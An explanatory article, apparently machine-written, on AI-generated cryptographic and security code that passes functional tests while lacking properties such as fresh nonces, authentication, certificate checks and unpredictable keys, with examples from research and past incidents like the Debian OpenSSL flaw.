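# AI-generated code that passes its tests but lacks security properties

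## What does it mean for working code to lack a security property?

AI-generated code can run, produce the right output and pass its tests, yet still leave the user's data unprotected, so that an attacker can read a message, change it, or guess the key behind it. Usually the model has left out a step, and the omission changes nothing the user can see. These omissions are unintended, unlike sabotage, in which someone plants a weakness on purpose. Many of the clearest cases come from cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep data secret and detect tampering, because a cryptographic program can have one wrong line and still produce the results its user expects.

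### Four programs that pass one test

Suppose a user asks an AI model for two functions, one to encrypt a text and one to decrypt it. Encryption uses a key, which is a secret string of bits, to turn readable text into ciphertext that looks like noise. Nobody should be able to recover the text without the key. The user then tests the functions by encrypting a text, decrypting the result and checking that it matches the original.

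```
text = "Pay Alice 100 dollars"
assert decrypt(key, encrypt(key, text)) == text
```

The second line stops the program with an error if the decrypted text differs from the original. This is a functional test, which checks that code gives the expected result on chosen inputs. All four versions below pass it. They use AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time. The plus sign joins two pieces of data. In every version, the decrypt function reverses the steps of encrypt.

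```
# Version 1: each block separately (ECB)
encrypt(key, text):
    for each 16-byte block of pad(text):
        output AES(key, block)
```

Version 1 uses electronic codebook mode, or ECB. In this mode, identical blocks of text always produce identical blocks of ciphertext, so the ciphertext exposes any repetition in the original. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), a study of the software that connects AI models to outside tools, lists ECB among its misuse rules for this reason. Someone who obtains a database encrypted this way can often tell which rows hold the same value without decrypting any of them.

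```
# Version 2: fixed nonce
encrypt(key, text):
    nonce = 12 zero bytes
    return nonce + AES_GCM_encrypt(key, nonce, text)
```

Version 2 uses a better mode, GCM, which takes a second input called a nonce, short for "number used once". A nonce need not be secret, but it must never repeat under the same key, and here it repeats every time. GCM turns the key and the nonce into a long stream of random-looking bits, *s*, and combines the stream with the text by XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the text wherever the stream has a 1. Two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ with the same nonce meet the same stream:

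*c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *s*, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The stream has cancelled out, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other, up to the length of the shorter one. Repetition also breaks GCM's protection against tampering. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) explains that it lets an attacker recover the key that guards against forgery and then forge ciphertexts.

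```
# Version 3: no authentication
encrypt(key, text):
    nonce = secure_random(16 bytes)
    return nonce + AES_CTR_encrypt(key, nonce, text)
```

Version 3 keeps the text secret but does not detect changes. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted text. The digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit in the usual encoding of text, so someone who can alter the data in transit could turn 100 dollars into 900. Decrypt would return the new amount with no error.

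```
# Version 4: correct
encrypt(key, text):
    nonce = secure_random(12 bytes)
    return nonce + AES_GCM_encrypt(key, nonce, text)
```

Version 4 differs from version 2 in one line. It draws a fresh nonce for every message, and GCM attaches a tag that makes decryption fail if anyone has changed the ciphertext.

The user's test cannot distinguish these programs because it checks only that decrypting undoes encrypting. Every version does this for every possible text, so adding more test messages would not help. Encrypt and decrypt functions that both returned the text unchanged would pass too.

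Versions 1 to 3 lack a security property, which is something that must hold even when an attacker chooses the inputs or observes the program. Finding the gap takes a security test, which runs the code on a hostile input and checks whether it behaves insecurely. One such test alters a byte of the ciphertext and requires decrypt to stop with an error. Version 3 fails this test, but version 2 passes because its fault appears only when someone compares two ciphertexts, so finding it would take a different test.

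Pairs like versions 2 and 4 are easy to construct. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 cryptographic programming tasks, each with a secure and a vulnerable reference program. The researchers created the vulnerable program by making the smallest edit to the secure one that introduced the flaw and kept the function intact, such as replacing a random value with a fixed one or bypassing a check. Both programs offer the same functions with the same inputs and outputs. The benchmark covers 58 types of flaw and includes only tasks where at least one could be introduced without changing the program's purpose.

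### Keys, passwords, signatures and certificates

The tag in version 4 serves as a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes it again and rejects the message if the two values differ. Authenticated encryption both hides the message and lets the receiver detect any change to it, and GCM is one widely used form. A programmer could also repair version 3 by adding a separate MAC over the nonce and the ciphertext.

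A MAC works only between parties who share a secret. A digital signature removes that limit by using two keys. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is how a computer can confirm that a software update came from its maker. A faulty checking function that accepts every signature will pass any test that uses only valid signatures.

The example does not show where the key came from. It should come from a secure random generator, whose values an attacker cannot predict even after seeing earlier ones. Most programming languages also offer an ordinary random function, meant for games and simulations, whose output looks just as irregular. The user's test would pass with a key from either source, or with a key made of zeros.

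Programs often have to turn a password that a person types into a cryptographic key. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a study of how code models use cryptographic libraries, lists this job, key derivation, as a separate function alongside encryption, MACs and random generation. Websites face a related problem when they store passwords for login. The safe method is password hashing, in which the site stores the output of a deliberately slow one-way function and, at each login, hashes what the visitor typed and compares the two. A salt is a random value, different for each user, that goes into the hash so that two people with the same password have different stored values. Login works the same way without a salt, but an attacker who steals the database can then test one guess against all users at once.

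Programs also send data over networks, usually using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. A TLS certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. A program that connects to the site must check the certificate's signature and the name on it. If it skips these checks, it still connects to the real site, but it will also connect to an impostor.

Few programmers write this machinery themselves. Most call a library through its API, which is the set of functions it offers and the inputs each one takes. Cryptographic API misuse means calling such a library in a way that runs but breaks the protection it is meant to give. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) lists constant or predictable keys, short keys and insecure modes of encryption among the common misuses of Java's standard security libraries. People wrote such code long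 before AI models did. Elsayed and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11,748 Android apps, 88% of which misused at least one cryptographic API.

A well-designed interface can rule out some mistakes, but not all. As Elsayed and colleagues describe, the Rust compiler rejects a key or nonce of the wrong length. It cannot check that a nonce is new. The correct Rust pattern creates an array of twelve zeros, overwrites it with random bytes on the next line, and then uses it as the nonce. If the overwriting line is missing, the compiler still accepts the twelve zeros as a valid nonce.

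### Who checks the code

Many users check AI-generated code by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program. Each account described one task and how the respondent judged the AI's output. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. About 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Respondents often wrote that they had "tested" a suggestion, which O'Brien and colleagues took to mean running it by hand unless the account described test code. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the method they reported.

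In vibe coding, people describe a program in ordinary language, judge the result mainly by running it, and ask again if it fails. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way, in equal groups of non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking it were non-developers. An earlier review of practitioners' accounts, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), found skipped quality checks in 36% of them, with error-free execution taken as a sign of quality.

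Professional developers do more checking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and test their own work over many steps. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% read through the changes and 38% relied on automated tests. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the true figures may well be lower. Comparing code with the requirements helps only if the requirements include security. Reading the changes could expose a fixed nonce, but only to a reader who knows what a nonce is for. Even then, plausible-looking code can hide problems, which 51% of respondents found hard to spot.

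The automated tests in such projects are mostly unit tests, small programs that each check one function. The encrypt-then-decrypt check is a typical example. Agents increasingly write these tests themselves, and Wu and colleagues' respondents gave agents high autonomy most often in testing. Anthropic's *Best practices*, the AI company's guide to its agent Claude Code, recommends a loop in which the agent does the work, runs a check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. This is a sound way to get a program to function, but if the check is the two-line test above, the loop can end at any of the four versions.

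The tests that agents write make this outcome more likely. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 runs in which six models from late 2025 tried to resolve 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. The share of tasks in which a model wrote new test files ranged from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 to 98.6% for MiniMax M2. Five models wrote enough tests to compare, and their files contained more statements that print a value than assertions. Between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions checked for one exact value, as the encrypt-then-decrypt test does. Only 3.5% to 9.2% allowed a range, an approximate value or an expected error. A tampering test belongs in this group because it passes only when decrypt reports an error. The study covered general software issues, so the figures do not measure how an agent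 would test encryption code in particular.

Another weakness is that tests may contain the same errors as the code when both come from the same model context, as *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns. A model that didn't account for tampering when it wrote version 3 may not test for it either. Correct output doesn't reveal speed any more than it reveals security. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers reran 30 accepted fixes, and 18 met their standard for a delivered improvement. The tests supplied with the fixes could not have distinguished those 18 from the other 12.

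### Why requests leave security out

A request normally describes what the program should do, and "encrypt this text" sounds as though it already covers security. Manolov and colleagues wrote one variant of each task to imitate such requests, asking for production-ready code with no explicit guidance on security. They counted a missing security-critical step, such as authentication in an encryption routine, as a vulnerability unless the prompt assigned that step elsewhere. This standard is closer to what the user wanted than judging the code only by the literal request, because people encrypt data when they expect someone to try to read or alter it.

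Users leave security out of their prompts partly because they don't know the risks. The most detailed prompt in the Rust study names the exact library calls for generating a key and a nonce, and it forbids using a nonce twice. A user who could write that prompt would hardly need the warning. But people who know the risks also leave them out. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with an AI assistant on tasks where security mattered but the instructions did not mention it. They report that all 14 left security out of their first prompt, including those who had just named the relevant dangers in the interview, although a later passage of the paper gives the figure as 12 of 14. Bappy and colleagues attribute this to tools that present code generation as a functional task,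 which leads developers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a rate, but the interviews should have made them think about security more than they would on a normal working day.

Records of ordinary use support this. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. An automatic scanner flagged the generated code in 1,214 English conversations, and only six of the users' follow-up messages in those conversations concerned secure coding. A language model categorized the messages, so the count is approximate, and both the assistants and their users have changed since.

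Developers can also give a coding agent standing instructions in a file that it reads at the start of each session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files for *Agent READMEs*. In their content analysis, 75.9% of files explained how to run the project's tests, while 14.8% mentioned security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a separate study of 12,110 rules files for the coding tool Cursor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. An agent working from a typical file therefore has instructions for testing whether its code works, but no security requirement to check it against.

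## Which security properties can a functional test miss, and why?

A functional test runs a program *f* on a fixed input *x* and compares the output with the value *y* that the test's author expected. A suite of *n* tests passes when *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*. The suite therefore checks the program only on inputs that somebody thought of. It also misses properties that aren't part of a single output, such as running time or whether two outputs have something in common.

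The encrypt-then-decrypt test only gives decrypt ciphertexts that encrypt has just made, but an attacker can also send invalid messages. In GCM with the usual 16-byte tag, exactly one of the 2¹²⁸ possible tags is correct for a given key, nonce and ciphertext, so the valid messages that the test covers make up only one part in 2¹²⁸ of what decrypt might receive.

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) count a program as secure only if it passes every functional test and no exploit test succeeds against it. The functional tests matter because broken code can easily pass security tests. For example, a decrypt function that reports an error for every input would pass any tampering test.

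Omissions differ in what it takes to find them.

| What is missing | Example | What the normal test shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check whose absence one hostile input reveals | Decrypt accepts an altered message | Honest messages decrypt correctly | One altered message that decrypt must refuse |
| A property visible only when someone compares runs | Every message uses the same nonce | Each message decrypts correctly | Two or more runs, compared with each other |
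| A property that no sample of outputs can certify | An attacker can predict the key | The key has the right length and works | Knowledge of where the key came from |
| A policy that the request never stated | One customer can open another's invoice | The page displays the invoice | A decision about who may see it, then a test |
| A strong enough parameter | The key is short, or the password hash has too few iterations | Encryption and login work | A comparison of the setting with a published minimum |

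Some faults fit more than one row. A tester can detect ECB, the mode that encrypts each block separately, by encrypting a text that contains the same 16-byte block twice and looking for a repeat in the ciphertext. The tester can also encrypt one text twice and compare the results.

### Missing authentication and verification

Authentication means establishing that a message, server or user is genuine. The code has to accept what is genuine and refuse everything else. A normal test checks only that the code accepts something genuine, so a program with no authentication check passes. Finding the missing check requires a negative test, which gives the code something fake and passes only if the code refuses it.

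A negative test can detect encryption that lacks an integrity check by altering a byte of the ciphertext and checking that decryption fails. The test should also alter the authentication tag, in more than one position, because a faulty verifier might compare only the tag's first byte. Altering the ciphertext changes the first byte of the correct tag about 255 times out of 256, so this verifier would nearly always reject the altered ciphertext and appear sound. Changing only the last byte of the tag would expose the fault, because the verifier would accept the altered tag.

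Functional tests can also miss a flaw in how a website verifies login tokens. Many websites issue a signed token at login, a short piece of data that names the user and that the browser sends back with each request. In the common JSON Web Token format, a label in the token names the algorithm used to sign it, and the standard includes a label for tokens with no signature. The verifying code should fix in advance which algorithm it will accept. If it follows the label, whoever writes the token can choose how it is checked. A normal test creates a token, verifies it and gets the right user back, so it passes even when the code has this flaw. A simple tampering test also passes, because the code still rejects a token with its usual label and a damaged signature. To expose the flaw, a test has to present tokens labelled with algorithms the site never uses, including the label for unsigned tokens,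 and require the code to reject them all.

A functional test can overlook a missing permission check if it only logs in as a user who is allowed access. Suppose a shop displays invoice 1001 at a web address ending in that number, and the code looks up the invoice without checking whose it is. A test that logs in as the customer who placed the order and checks the amounts will pass. A negative test would expose the flaw by requesting the same page while logged in as someone else and expecting a refusal.

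The best-known precedents involved certificate checking, years before AI models wrote much code. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) treats the two checks on a TLS certificate as separate programming tasks. One checks that the certificate's signatures lead back to an authority the program trusts, and the other checks that its name matches the server's hostname. The paper's opening example of misuse is a developer who sets up a secure connection and then tells the library to trust every hostname. A normal functional test misses this mistake because it connects to the real server, which succeeds with or without the name check.

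In 2012, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, ran the negative test on software other than web browsers. They diverted each program's connection to a server of their own, which presented several certificates:

- one that they had signed themselves, with the correct name;
- one that they had signed themselves, with a wrong name;
- a genuine certificate that a trusted authority had issued for an unrelated domain.

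A correct program refuses all connections to impostor servers. Amazon's and PayPal's libraries for sending payment details and Chase's mobile banking app for Android made such connections, so an impostor could have collected card details and bank passwords.

The libraries that implement the protocol were mostly correct, but other programs called them incorrectly. The data-transfer library cURL has a setting for the name check whose safe value is 2. PHP libraries from Amazon and PayPal set it to "true", which was silently converted to 1, and at that value cURL checked only that the certificate contained some name. PayPal released this line in April 2012 to fix an earlier version that turned off certificate checks altogether. A connection to the real PayPal server would succeed with the original code, the failed fix or the correct value, so the normal test would pass in all three cases.

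Normal testing can even push developers to remove a security check. A test server often has a self-signed certificate, which a correct program rejects, so the functional test fails until the developer turns off certificate validation. Georgiev and colleagues found that developers who did this sometimes forgot to turn it back on before release. They also quote a programmer who thanked the writer of a tutorial on disabling validation for solving the "biggest problem in the project".

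Fahl, Harbach and colleagues looked for the same faults in Android apps in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012). Groupon's app for merchants, one of the Android apps in Georgiev and colleagues' study, disabled validation in two ways, by accepting any hostname and by installing a certificate check that accepted any certificate.

### Are these only poor tests?

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that proper unit testing should have found most of the faults during development. Developers had evidently never tested many of the programs with any certificate other than the intended server's. This suggests that functional tests may miss security properties only because developers write poor tests. That is largely true for missing checks, since each negative test above runs in an ordinary test framework, takes a few lines of code and gives a clear pass or fail.

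Cryptographers at Google took the same view when they built a public set of unit tests that try known attacks on cryptographic libraries. *Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016) announced the tests, which were meant to spare developers from reading hundreds of academic papers to find those attacks. The first release had more than 80 test cases, which had already uncovered over 40 security bugs, some of which let the team recover private keys from widely used implementations.

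C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, now maintains the collection as files of test vectors, each listing a cryptographic function's inputs and the correct outcome. The files cover AES-GCM, MACs, signatures and newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Issue titles on CodeTriage's *wycheproof* page also mention a file for JSON Web Signature, the format behind many signed tokens. C2SP encourages library developers to run the vectors on every change, because outside testing finds a flaw only after they have accepted the code.

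Many vectors are labeled "invalid", meaning the function must reject them. A test in Fuchsia, Google's operating system, uses them to check AES-GCM. It joins the nonce, ciphertext and tag from the vector, calls decrypt, and fails if an invalid case decrypts successfully. Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL has vectors that test whether verification checks the whole tag, which would catch the careless verifier described above. Another BoringSSL file contains a MAC computed with the wrong hash function and cut to the expected length. The Go programming language project (2026) runs the AES-GCM vectors on its own library.

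Bleichenbacher and Duong warn that a library that passes is safe only from the attacks in the collection. The vectors also test libraries rather than the programs that call them. Each AES-GCM vector supplies its own key and nonce, so it can't test how an application chooses its nonces. An application that calls a flawless library with a nonce of twelve zero bytes every time has a fault that none of these vectors can detect.

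Negative tests also depend on choosing the right hostile input. Apache Libcloud, a Python library for managing cloud services, compared the name on a certificate with the site's name, but its matching rule was so loose that it accepted a certificate for oogle.com when connecting to google.com. A test using a genuine certificate for an unrelated domain, which revealed flaws in many other programs, would not have revealed this one.

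AI agents can test their code thoroughly without trying a hostile input. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents real software projects to complete from descriptions of what the code should do, then graded the results with hidden functional and security tests. In one task, the model Kimi-K3 rewrote a Java class that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote its own tests, increasing the number of checks from 27 to 33, and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but it didn't test an archive designed to do harm. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded data with a default setting that lets the data specify which kinds of program object to create. Two other models chose the safe setting and passed both sets of tests.

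### Properties that only a comparison can reveal

All the negative tests so far judge a single run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, showed that some security policies cannot work this way. They describe a run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states that the system passes through, and they represent the system by the set *T* of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of its traces is acceptable:

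*T* ⊆ *P*.

One example of a trace property is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run that reads a file and then sends data breaks the rule, whatever happens in other runs. Access control is also a trace property, because an operation that exceeds a user's rights is a violation by itself.

A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable systems, each represented by its full set of traces. The system satisfies it if

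*T* ∈ **H**.

Whether a run is acceptable can now depend on what other runs the system has. This login function shows why that matters:

```
login(name, password):
    if name not in accounts:
        return "No such user"
    if password is wrong for name:
        return "Wrong password"
    return "Welcome"
```

All three messages are accurate, and a functional test would check for exactly these. But anyone can enter a name with a made-up password and learn whether that person has an account. On a website for people with a particular illness, this would reveal something private. The missing policy is that a failed login must produce the same answer whether or not the account exists.

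No rule about single runs can express that policy, because every run of the leaky function is also a run of one of two harmless programs. One program answers every failed login with "No such user" and the other answers every failed login with "Wrong password", so neither reveals anything about the accounts. A rule would have to accept every run of both programs, and would therefore accept the leaky function as well.

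A pair of runs does expose the leak. In one run, Alice has an account, and in the other she does not. The tester enters her name and the same wrong password both times, and the answers differ. For any two failed logins *r*₁ and *r*₂, the policy requires that

if typed(*r*₁) = typed(*r*₂), then answer(*r*₁) = answer(*r*₂),

even when the lists of accounts differ. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy of this type 2-safety. Whenever a system violates such a policy, at most two runs are enough to prove it, each observed for a finite time, and nothing that the system does later can undo the proof.

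Detecting nonce reuse takes two runs, if each encryption counts as a run, because any nonce is acceptable on its own, even twelve zero bytes. It also takes two runs to show that a password check is slower when more of the guess is right, provided the record of each run includes its duration. Violations of other policies take more runs to show. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, it takes *k* runs to show that the system reveals the whole secret.

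A programmer can follow a specification exactly and still break a security policy that the specification satisfies. For example, a specification might allow a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with a free choice among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer writes a version that always outputs the secret bit, the specification allows every run, but the output reveals the secret. This cannot happen with a trace property, which each run satisfies or violates on its own, so removing some runs cannot make the remaining ones unacceptable.

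Poor tests are only part of the reason functional tests miss this leak. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a 2-safety policy on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on two copies running side by side. A developer can use the same idea in a unit test by setting up two lists of accounts, calling login on each and checking that the answers are equal, whatever they are. The usual functional tests would hinder a repair, since a test that expects "No such user" fails once someone fixes the leak by giving the same message for an unknown username and a wrong password.

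The test's author also has to record everything an attacker could observe. If two messages match but one arrives later, comparing their text won't reveal the difference. Response times also vary between runs for harmless reasons, so comparing them takes many measurements and a statistical test.

### Properties that no sample can certify

For some security policies, no finite number of runs can show that a system violates the policy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs. No matter how slow the observed runs are, the system might have enough fast ones to bring the mean below the limit.

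Testing a sample of keys cannot show that they are unpredictable, because whether an attacker can predict a key depends on what the attacker knows about its origin, and the key itself does not contain that information. For example, a program could take a thousand keys saved from a secure random generator and hand them out in order. The keys would pass the same statistical tests as before, but anyone with a copy of the list would know which key comes next. A suspicious-looking key does not prove a fault either, since a secure generator of 128-bit keys can produce all zeros with the same probability as any other key, 1 in 2¹²⁸.

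Outputs can still give strong grounds for suspicion. If a program produces the same key twice, the developer should find out why. But no sample of outputs, however large, can establish that the generator is secure. The developer has to read the code that produces the values and find out which generator it calls.

### Policies and settings that nobody stated

A permission check is easy to test once someone has decided who has permission. Clarkson and Schneider's formal definition of access control relies on a table that lists each user's rights over each object. The shop's developer needs the same information to write the negative test for invoices. It seems obvious that a stranger should not see invoice 1001, but it is less clear whether a warehouse worker should, or a colleague of the customer whose company paid. This information is in neither the request to build an invoice page nor the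 code. A better tester could ask about these cases, but someone with authority over the shop has to decide them before anyone can write a correct test.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark suggests that unstated policies are especially hard for AI agents. Its task descriptions covered only functionality. The researchers grouped the results by what the defence had to do, and the figures below are the shares of attempts in each group, pooled over six models, that passed both the functional and the security tests.

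| Type of weakness | What the defence requires | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Keeping reads and writes within the intended memory | 34.3% |
| Access control | Deciding who may act | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Deciding which inputs to reject | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Deciding which addresses a server may contact on a user's behalf | 2.4% |
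| Information exposure | Deciding which data to withhold | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the surrounding code shows what security requires. A programmer can see from the code that an array needs a bounds check, and careful programmers include one anyway, but nothing in the code shows which data a response should withhold. This explanation is plausible, but the lowest figures come from few scenarios, eight for information exposure and seven for request forgery. Each information exposure scenario came in three sizes, and six models succeeded in only one of the 144 attempts. The tasks in both categories may also have been difficult for other reasons.

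The scenarios came from real vulnerabilities with known fixes, so the policies were not arbitrary. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to fail an agent for breaking a policy nobody gave it. The access-control result also shows that agents can sometimes infer such a policy. A general request for security does not seem to be enough. When the researchers reran four of the models with an added sentence asking for secure code, information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom.

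Functional tests can also miss weak cryptographic parameters, because no input, even a hostile one, makes the weaker program give a wrong answer. Cryptographers have published recommended values for these parameters. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2⁶⁴ times as many possibilities as a 64-bit key. A password hash's iteration count is the number of times it repeats an internal step to slow down guessing. Login gives the same result with 1,000 iterations as with 100,000, but an attacker who has stolen the stored hashes needs about 100 times as much computation for each guess at the higher setting.

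A test can read the iteration count and compare it with the recommended minimum. This takes one line, but the test's author has to know the minimum and keep it up to date. Password guessing gets faster as computers improve, so an iteration count that was once adequate can become too low while the code stays the same and every test still passes.

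## How can randomness look right and still be predictable?

Bits look random when zeros and ones turn up about equally often and nobody can find a pattern in them. They are unpredictable when an attacker who knows how the program works can't guess the next bit better than by tossing a coin. Keys must be unpredictable, but a program's output can look random and still be predictable. The generator below uses AES to scramble the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

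```
random_stream(seed):
    for i = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        output AES(seed, i)
```

Cryptographers call the output pseudorandom because fixed rules determine all of it from a starting value, the seed. With a secret seed of 128 random bits, nobody can predict the stream without breaking AES. With a seed of zero, the stream looks just as irregular, but anyone with a copy of the program can reproduce all of it. Statistical tests do not distinguish between the two cases. Saarinen (2022) points out in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that standard ciphers and hash functions pass such tests even without a secret seed.

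General-purpose random functions, the kind meant for simulations, can be weak even when the seed is secret. One classic design multiplies its current state by a constant and keeps the remainder:

```
state = (state * 950706376) % 2147483647
```

The state is a whole number below 2³¹, so an attacker can try all two billion starting values. A 128-bit key built from this generator's output has the right length, but at most 2³¹ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys can occur.

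Cryptographers measure unpredictability as entropy. One common version, min-entropy, depends on the attacker's best guess. If the likeliest value has probability *p*, then

*H* = −log₂ *p*.

A uniformly random 128-bit seed has 128 bits of entropy, while a seed that the attacker knows has none. If a program uses the time in seconds as its seed and the attacker knows the day, the attacker has 86,400 seeds to try, which is about 16.4 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. A key generated from that seed by fixed rules has no more entropy than the seed, however long the key is.

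### What the NIST documents certify

The best-known statistical tests for randomness are the 15 described in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), which NIST, the US standards agency, published as SP 800-22. The simplest counts the ones in a sequence of ones and zeros. A million random bits should contain about 500,000 ones, and at the common 1% threshold the sequence fails if the count is off by more than about 1,288. By design, one in a hundred truly random sequences also fails at that threshold.

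Rukhin and colleagues write that "no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator", and that anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can predict every value. People have used the suite as proof of security anyway. Saarinen cites a paper that relied on it to present DNA synthesis as a source of random numbers, without assessing entropy.

An appendix to SP 800-22 describes nine reference generators, including the multiplying one above. Saarinen judges all nine unsuitable for modern cryptography, although many pass the tests. One outputs its entire internal state, so anyone who sees a single block can compute the next. The tests can also reject useful sources, since good physical noise is rarely uniform and would fail them if tested before processing. In April 2022, NIST decided to revise SP 800-22, in part to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators (NIST, 2022).

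A later NIST standard, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B; Sonmez, Barker and colleagues, 2018), sets requirements for the entropy sources that supply the seed. These sources collect unpredictable events, such as noise in an electrical circuit. In slides on a draft of the standard, Kelsey, a co-author, listed what a manufacturer must supply, including a full description of the source, a reason to believe it has entropy, and an estimate of how much. The device must also run health tests to check that the source is still working.

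Evaluators generally need the raw noise because processing can hide a defect. If a noise source breaks and emits only zeros, hashing a count of those zeros still produces random-looking output. Saarinen complains that the standard only suggests providing a mathematical model of how the noise arises, whereas a German evaluation scheme requires one.

Validation under SP 800-90B gives evidence about the entropy source. Companion standards cover the algorithm that stretches a seed into a long stream of bits, and how to combine that algorithm with an entropy source. Validation under these standards cannot show that a particular application calls the validated generator instead of its language's ordinary random function.

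### The Debian fault

For twenty months, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, generated cryptographic keys that worked but came from almost no entropy. The fault was in Debian's own modified copy of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that many web servers use. Debian's security advisory of 13 May 2008, Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, dates the first faulty copy to 17 September 2006.

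*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) traces the failure to a change Debian made to OpenSSL. A memory-error checker had warned that OpenSSL was reading memory before anything had written to it. Debian's fix removed the cause of the warning, but it also broke the function that adds fresh random data to the generator. After the change, that function mixed in only the length of the data.

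The main thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program, with 32,768 possible values. The type of computer and the handling of one optional file made a difference too. Yilek and colleagues allowed for three types of computer and three cases for the file:

32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys of each length.

An attacker could generate them all in hours or days and then look up the private key for any public key on the list.

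Comparing two keys would probably not have revealed the fault, because a second run normally has a different process ID and so produces a different key. If all process IDs were equally likely, a tester would need about 213 keys from one type of system for a 50% chance of seeing a repeat.

Installing the corrected library did not repair existing keys, and a weak key stayed weak when copied to an unaffected machine. Yilek and colleagues checked popular web servers daily from the fourth day after the announcement. Of the roughly 52,000 that responded, 751 had weak keys, and 30% of those still had them almost six months later. Some weak keys lasted far longer. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, named after the fault's catalogue number, Böck (2024) examined 355,055 published keys for signing email and found that 855 came from the faulty generator. Most of these were copies of a single key.

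### Keys that share a prime

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues later found weak keys on a much larger scale when they surveyed the whole internet for *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012). They collected public keys from 12.8 million hosts that used TLS and 10.2 million that used SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Using only this public data, they computed the private keys of 0.50% of the TLS hosts and 1.06% of the SSH hosts.

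Many of the keys were for RSA, a system whose public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Factoring a well-made *N* of the usual size was beyond any publicly known effort in 2012, but two keys that share a prime give each other away:

*N*₁ = *p* × *q*₁ and *N*₂ = *p* × *q*₂, so gcd(*N*₁, *N*₂) = *p*.

The greatest common divisor, or gcd, of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 77 and 91 it is 7, and dividing by 7 leaves 11 and 13. A computer can do the same for a pair of full-sized keys in about 15 microseconds. Heninger and colleagues used a faster method than comparing pairs one at a time, and checked 11 million distinct keys against each other in 1.3 hours for about $5.

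Two devices should never pick the same large prime by chance. Nearly all the weak keys came from routers, firewalls and similar equipment that generates keys automatically when first switched on. Such a device may have no keyboard, disk or working clock to supply entropy. To imitate one, Heninger and colleagues disabled some of Linux's entropy sources and started a computer 1,000 times. The operating system's random output was entirely predictable and repeatable at the point where the SSH server would start.

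Adding a little entropy late in key generation could make the keys easier to break. OpenSSL mixed the current time in seconds into its generator while it was making a key. If two devices began in the same state and the clock ticked over during the search for the second prime, they got the same *p* but different values of *q*. Anyone could then compute both private keys from the two public keys. If both primes had matched, each device would have held the other's private key, but outsiders could not have computed it from the public keys.

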